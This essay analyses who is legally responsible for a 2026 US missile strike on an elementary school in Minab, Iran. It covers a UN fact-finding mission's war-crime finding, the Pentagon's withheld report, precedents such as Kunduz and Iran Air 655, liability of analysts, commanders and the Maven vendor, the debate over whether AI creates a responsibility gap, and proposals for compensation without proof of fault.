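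Nobody has to prove criminal intent to hold a state responsible. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. In 2004, the arbitration commission that the two countries set up after their war held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, although it was not convinced that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood. The commission used Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as its standard, even though Eritrea had never joined the protocol.

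### The Minab strike under these rules

Just Security says the attack on the school was, on its face, a violation of the rule of distinction because the building was civilian. Under the American view, however, an attack is lawful if the people who ordered it reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. On that view, distinction and precaution both depend largely on whether anyone checked the target properly.

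There is a strong case that the United States failed to take adequate precautions. The target was a fixed building, planners had weeks or more to prepare, and ordinary satellite images showed a playground. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said the findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

In its defence, the United States could point out that officers at Central Command received the label from the agency responsible for it, that people had reviewed the site several times, and that the command was preparing more than 1,000 targets for the first day. But the workload isn't a good excuse, since the United States chose the date of the attack and the number of targets. The United States could also point out that Iran had let a school operate beside a naval base, even though defenders must also try to keep civilians away from military objectives. But an attacker's duties still apply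 when the defender fails to do this.

Just Security reports three hits on the school compound and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. The UN's investigators report two hits on the school itself, a short time apart, and say the second killed children who had moved upstairs. The crew may have had no chance to stop the later missiles if it fired them all together, but if it had time to reassess the target between missiles, the duty to cancel would apply to each one separately.

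The most serious official finding came in September from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News article published by Global Issues, reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. The mission called for full compensation. It also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article by the activist outlet YAC News that quotes the report.

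"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the mission had limited access. The Jerusalem Post reports that the mission asked to visit the site and did not get permission. Washington did not answer the mission's three letters, according to Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reports that the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

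Lawyers soon criticised the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects its war-crimes analysis, while Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

The word "indiscriminate" is hard to apply to the Minab strike because it usually describes an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective. The missiles accurately hit a building that officers had chosen and apparently believed was military. If the word covered every attack whose target turned out to be civilian, it would cover even careful strikes made by mistake. A war-crime finding therefore needs evidence of what the attackers knew, and most of that evidence is in an unpublished American government report.

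### Did the bypassed warnings make it reckless?

Criminal lawyers usually distinguish negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, from recklessness, which is knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Just Security judged a war-crimes prosecution unlikely in March, when the public evidence pointed to negligence. In July, CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence for "expediency", which could support a case for recklessness.

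The case for recklessness is that people saw the danger and chose to act quickly anyway. Their own targeting platform displayed the warnings. The United States was starting the war, so no incoming attack forced it to strike a low-priority building that morning. It could have left unchecked fixed targets until staff had time to look at them. Commanders could also know that some records were probably wrong without knowing which ones.

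A calculation with the earlier illustrative figures supports this argument. If 13 in 1,000 seven-year-old military records describe buildings that are now protected, the risk for any one target is only 1.3%. But for a commander who approves 300 such targets, the chance that at least one is protected is:

1 − 0.987³⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The case against starts with the same 1.3%. A commander looking at one target sees a building that is probably military, and may reasonably expect vetting, the no-strike list and the legal review to catch an exception. As far as anyone has reported, the warnings were general, so staff might have seen them as routine. There was also a real military reason to update the missile launchers first.

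The risk looks small or large depending on which decision a court examines. The duty to verify applies to each attack, but bypassing the warnings may have been a single decision that covered many attacks. If so, the combined risk seems the fairer measure. The most important facts are who saw the warnings, how specific they were, and whether anyone proposed delaying strikes on the unchecked targets. If an officer dismissed a note on the school's record, the case for recklessness would be strong. On the present evidence, negligence is likely and recklessness is possible but unproven.

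Recklessness would probably not meet the Rome Statute's usual requirement of intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, which the United States could veto.

### What followed six strikes

| Strike | Public admission | Report released | People punished | Compensation |
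|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Same day | Redacted version after about seven weeks | Nobody | $61.8 million for victims' families in a 1996 settlement |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Within a day | Official explanations from June 1999, but no full report at the time | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | $4.5 million for victims, $28 million for the building |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Within days | Redacted version after almost seven months | 16 people, through administrative measures | $6,000 for a death, $3,000 for an injury, plus money to rebuild |
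| Flight 752, 2020 | After three days of denial | Final civil report after 14 months | Ten members of the armed forces sentenced in 2023 | Iran offered $150,000 per victim; several governments are still pursuing it |
| Kabul, 2021 | After 19 days | Summary only; full report classified | Nobody | US promised payments and help to resettle |
| Minab, 2026 | No formal acceptance of responsibility | No | None reported | None reported |

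No American in these cases faced a criminal trial. Iran gave the longest sentence to the commander of the missile launcher, but relatives of the victims called the trial a sham.

The size of the payments seems to have depended little on fault. Under the 1996 settlement, the United States paid $300,000 for each wage earner killed on the airliner, fifty times what it paid for a death at Kunduz. Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, while the families in Kunduz had no court that could make the United States pay. The United States called the airliner payments *ex gratia*, meaning that it paid without admitting legal liability.

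Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that American officials have described these attacks in similar language. They called the Kunduz strike a "tragic incident", the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake" and the downing of the airliner "a tragic and regrettable accident". These phrases express regret without conceding that anybody broke the law.

### Nine months without a Minab report

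The wait for the Minab investigation's report is already longer than the wait for the Kunduz one. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The investigating general submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May, Central Command's commander, Admiral Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Shalev adds that Cooper acknowledged the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, the closest thing so far to an official admission.

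The military had good evidence much earlier. Sources told Cohen that within a week, the first two stages of the damage assessment had pointed to American responsibility. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, cites officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who said that Washington knew within hours.

Cohen's sources suspected a political motive for not ordering the third stage, the full intelligence review. A year earlier, a similar review by the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. The official explanation, that the independent inquiry took the review's place, has some merit, because the same agency had labeled the school as military and would have been examining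 its own work. But according to the sources, Central Command also restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders still attacking Iran could not learn from them.

In June, senators tried to force the release of the report by threatening, in a draft defence bill, to withhold three-quarters of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). The bill called for "unredacted civilian harm investigations", according to an AP story carried by the radio station WOKV. Asked about the strike that week, Trump replied, "Mistakes are made; a war is nasty", as quoted in NTD's *Senators Seek to Tie Hegseth's Travel Funding to Release of Iran School*.

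On 13 July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for the complete investigation, a public version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all within a week (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 24 July, Senator Kaine sent seven more questions, including who still had to approve the report and by what criteria, and gave Hegseth until 14 August to answer. The report was not published by either deadline. Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

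Bloomberg reported that the report on the attack on the Minab school had been nearly finished for months when Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold it until after the midterms, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would publish it when the time came, according to *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”* (惠, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

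By early December, after the elections, there was still no report that the investigation's results had been released. Two weeks after the vote, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still based its assessment of the strike's legality on "the available evidence". According to Just Security, states must investigate credible allegations like this one, and the Pentagon's own rules also require it to do so. That duty is well established, but a legal duty to publish the results is harder to show, so Congress is the main source of pressure to release them.

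### From the analyst to the state

Many people handled the school's record, and the law treats them very differently.

An analyst who failed to update the label could face a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code. Just Security calls this the most realistic criminal charge, because prosecutors would need to prove only that the analyst had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. But Article 92 covers uniformed personnel, and many intelligence analysts are civilians, who would more likely face dismissal. Military law's general five-year limit on prosecution may also already protect anyone whose neglect ended in 2019.

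It would be especially unfair to punish the analyst who noticed the changes that year and recorded them in the wrong tool, and others would learn from the punishment that it is safest to record nothing.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which owned the database, had a duty to keep the record current, but a court-martial can't try an agency. Its managers could say that their superiors had told them to give Iran's navy a low priority. Congress can change an agency's budget or its leaders, which is a political penalty rather than a legal one.

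The vendor has the strongest protection. Crootof writes that the government protects contractors from product liability. Part of that protection comes from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The court decided that a manufacturer has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that the manufacturer knew about and the government did not.

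The last condition could matter for Palantir. If the company knew that officers expected Maven to find stale records and did not tell them otherwise, someone could argue that it failed to give a necessary warning. Nobody has shown that it knew. In an earlier case, relatives of the passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis system, and in 1992 an appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. If courts still follow that reasoning, the families from Minab would probably lose before any judge examined Maven's design. The Pentagon could refuse to renew a contract with Palantir, but that would not compensate the families.

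The most plausible individual to hold responsible is a commander who knowingly bypassed the warnings, because that commander knew of the risk and had the authority to wait. Dereliction of duty would again be easier to prove than a war crime. Just Security also considers command responsibility, under which a superior answers for crimes by subordinates. According to Just Security, the Rome Statute requires a commander to have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. However, the statute applies the second standard to civilian superiors, while for military commanders it is enough that they should have known. This lower standard would not help prosecutors much here, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime, and everyone below the commander may have made an honest mistake.

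In principle, the state is the easiest to hold responsible, since it answers for the conduct of its armed forces and intelligence agencies no matter which official made the error. In practice, Iran has no obvious court where it could sue. It brought the airliner case under treaties on civil aviation, which don't cover a school, and the United States has withdrawn from the friendship treaty that Iran used in later cases. American courts generally don't hear claims for damage caused by combat. The most likely route to compensation is a political settlement, like the one reached in 1996.

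### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that learning machines will make it impossible to blame anyone fairly. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can understand and control what it does. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning can do neither fully, so he concluded that no one will be responsible for some of its actions.

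Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered a case in which such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could behave unexpectedly. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, since a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death.

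The usual reply is that existing duties are enough to settle who is responsible. People decide to deploy a system, choose its data and set the limits on its use, and they can answer for those choices even if they couldn't predict a particular output. Similarly, an owner who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if nobody could have predicted which child.

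This reply works well for systems with known error rates. If the reports on Lavender are right, the army approved it despite knowing that about a tenth of the names were wrong. Whoever approved it could not have known which names were wrong, but would find it hard to claim an honest mistake.

Sparrow's argument does not fit Minab, where people chose the building and approved the strike. There, as in the Belgrade bombing, many people each contributed a small failure, and nobody's share looks like a crime. Large organisations had this problem long before AI. The same problem appears in Just Security's analysis, which recommends charging any individual whose neglect can be identified but also observes that a lawyer's reliance on the false label points to "a systemic rather than individual failure".

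But AI can widen this older gap. Reviewers who believe software screens every record for inconsistencies have a better excuse for trusting a record it did not flag. Each reviewer's mistake may then be reasonable, even though the organisation as a whole was careless. The fairest response would be to shift responsibility towards the people who bought and installed the software, and to ask whether they told its users what it did not check.

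Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even if that person had little control. Just Security insists that a human must remain accountable when a force approves a strike. An officer with 20 seconds and one screen could formally meet that requirement and still take the blame for a decision they barely controlled. Blaming the officer is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse.

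The launcher commander convicted over the downing of Flight 752 is a partial example. Investigators blamed him for firing without permission, so he was not a helpless operator. But after he received a long sentence, Canada still had questions about the people who commanded him.

### Compensation without proof of a crime

Rebecca Crootof argues that compensation should not depend on finding a guilty person. In *War Torts* (2016), she proposed that states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when nobody intended it, much as a factory may have to pay for a dangerous leak without having committed a crime. She has since argued for compensating civilians harmed in war more generally. In her essay on Minab, she writes that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental civilian harm, and that the lack of one removes an incentive to learn from mistakes.

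Her essay may overstate how far the law treats Minab as an accident. A careless failure to verify a target is a violation, as the Mekele decision shows, and a state that commits a violation owes reparation. The families' main obstacles are that the attacker keeps secret the records they would need to prove carelessness, and that no court exists to hear their claim. Under strict liability, they would need to prove only that an American missile caused the deaths, which public evidence already shows almost beyond doubt.

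The amounts would depend on who set them. The United States would owe about $29 million at the 1996 rates, if the 123 young children Airwars identified were counted as non-wage earners at $150,000 each and the other 34 victims as wage earners. At the Kunduz rate it would owe less than $1 million. Even the larger sum is small compared with the cost of the war, so a defence secretary might not hire more analysts just to avoid the payments. A state could also come to treat them as a routine expense.

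Crootof hopes that formal recognition of each death would add pressure that money does not. Governments would have to agree to a system that would expose their mistakes, and the ones that bomb most often have the least reason to join. A country could start alone by paying a fixed amount within a few months of any strike that its own damage assessment attributes to it, and dealing with guilt later. According to CNN, the first two stages had produced that attribution for Minab within a week.
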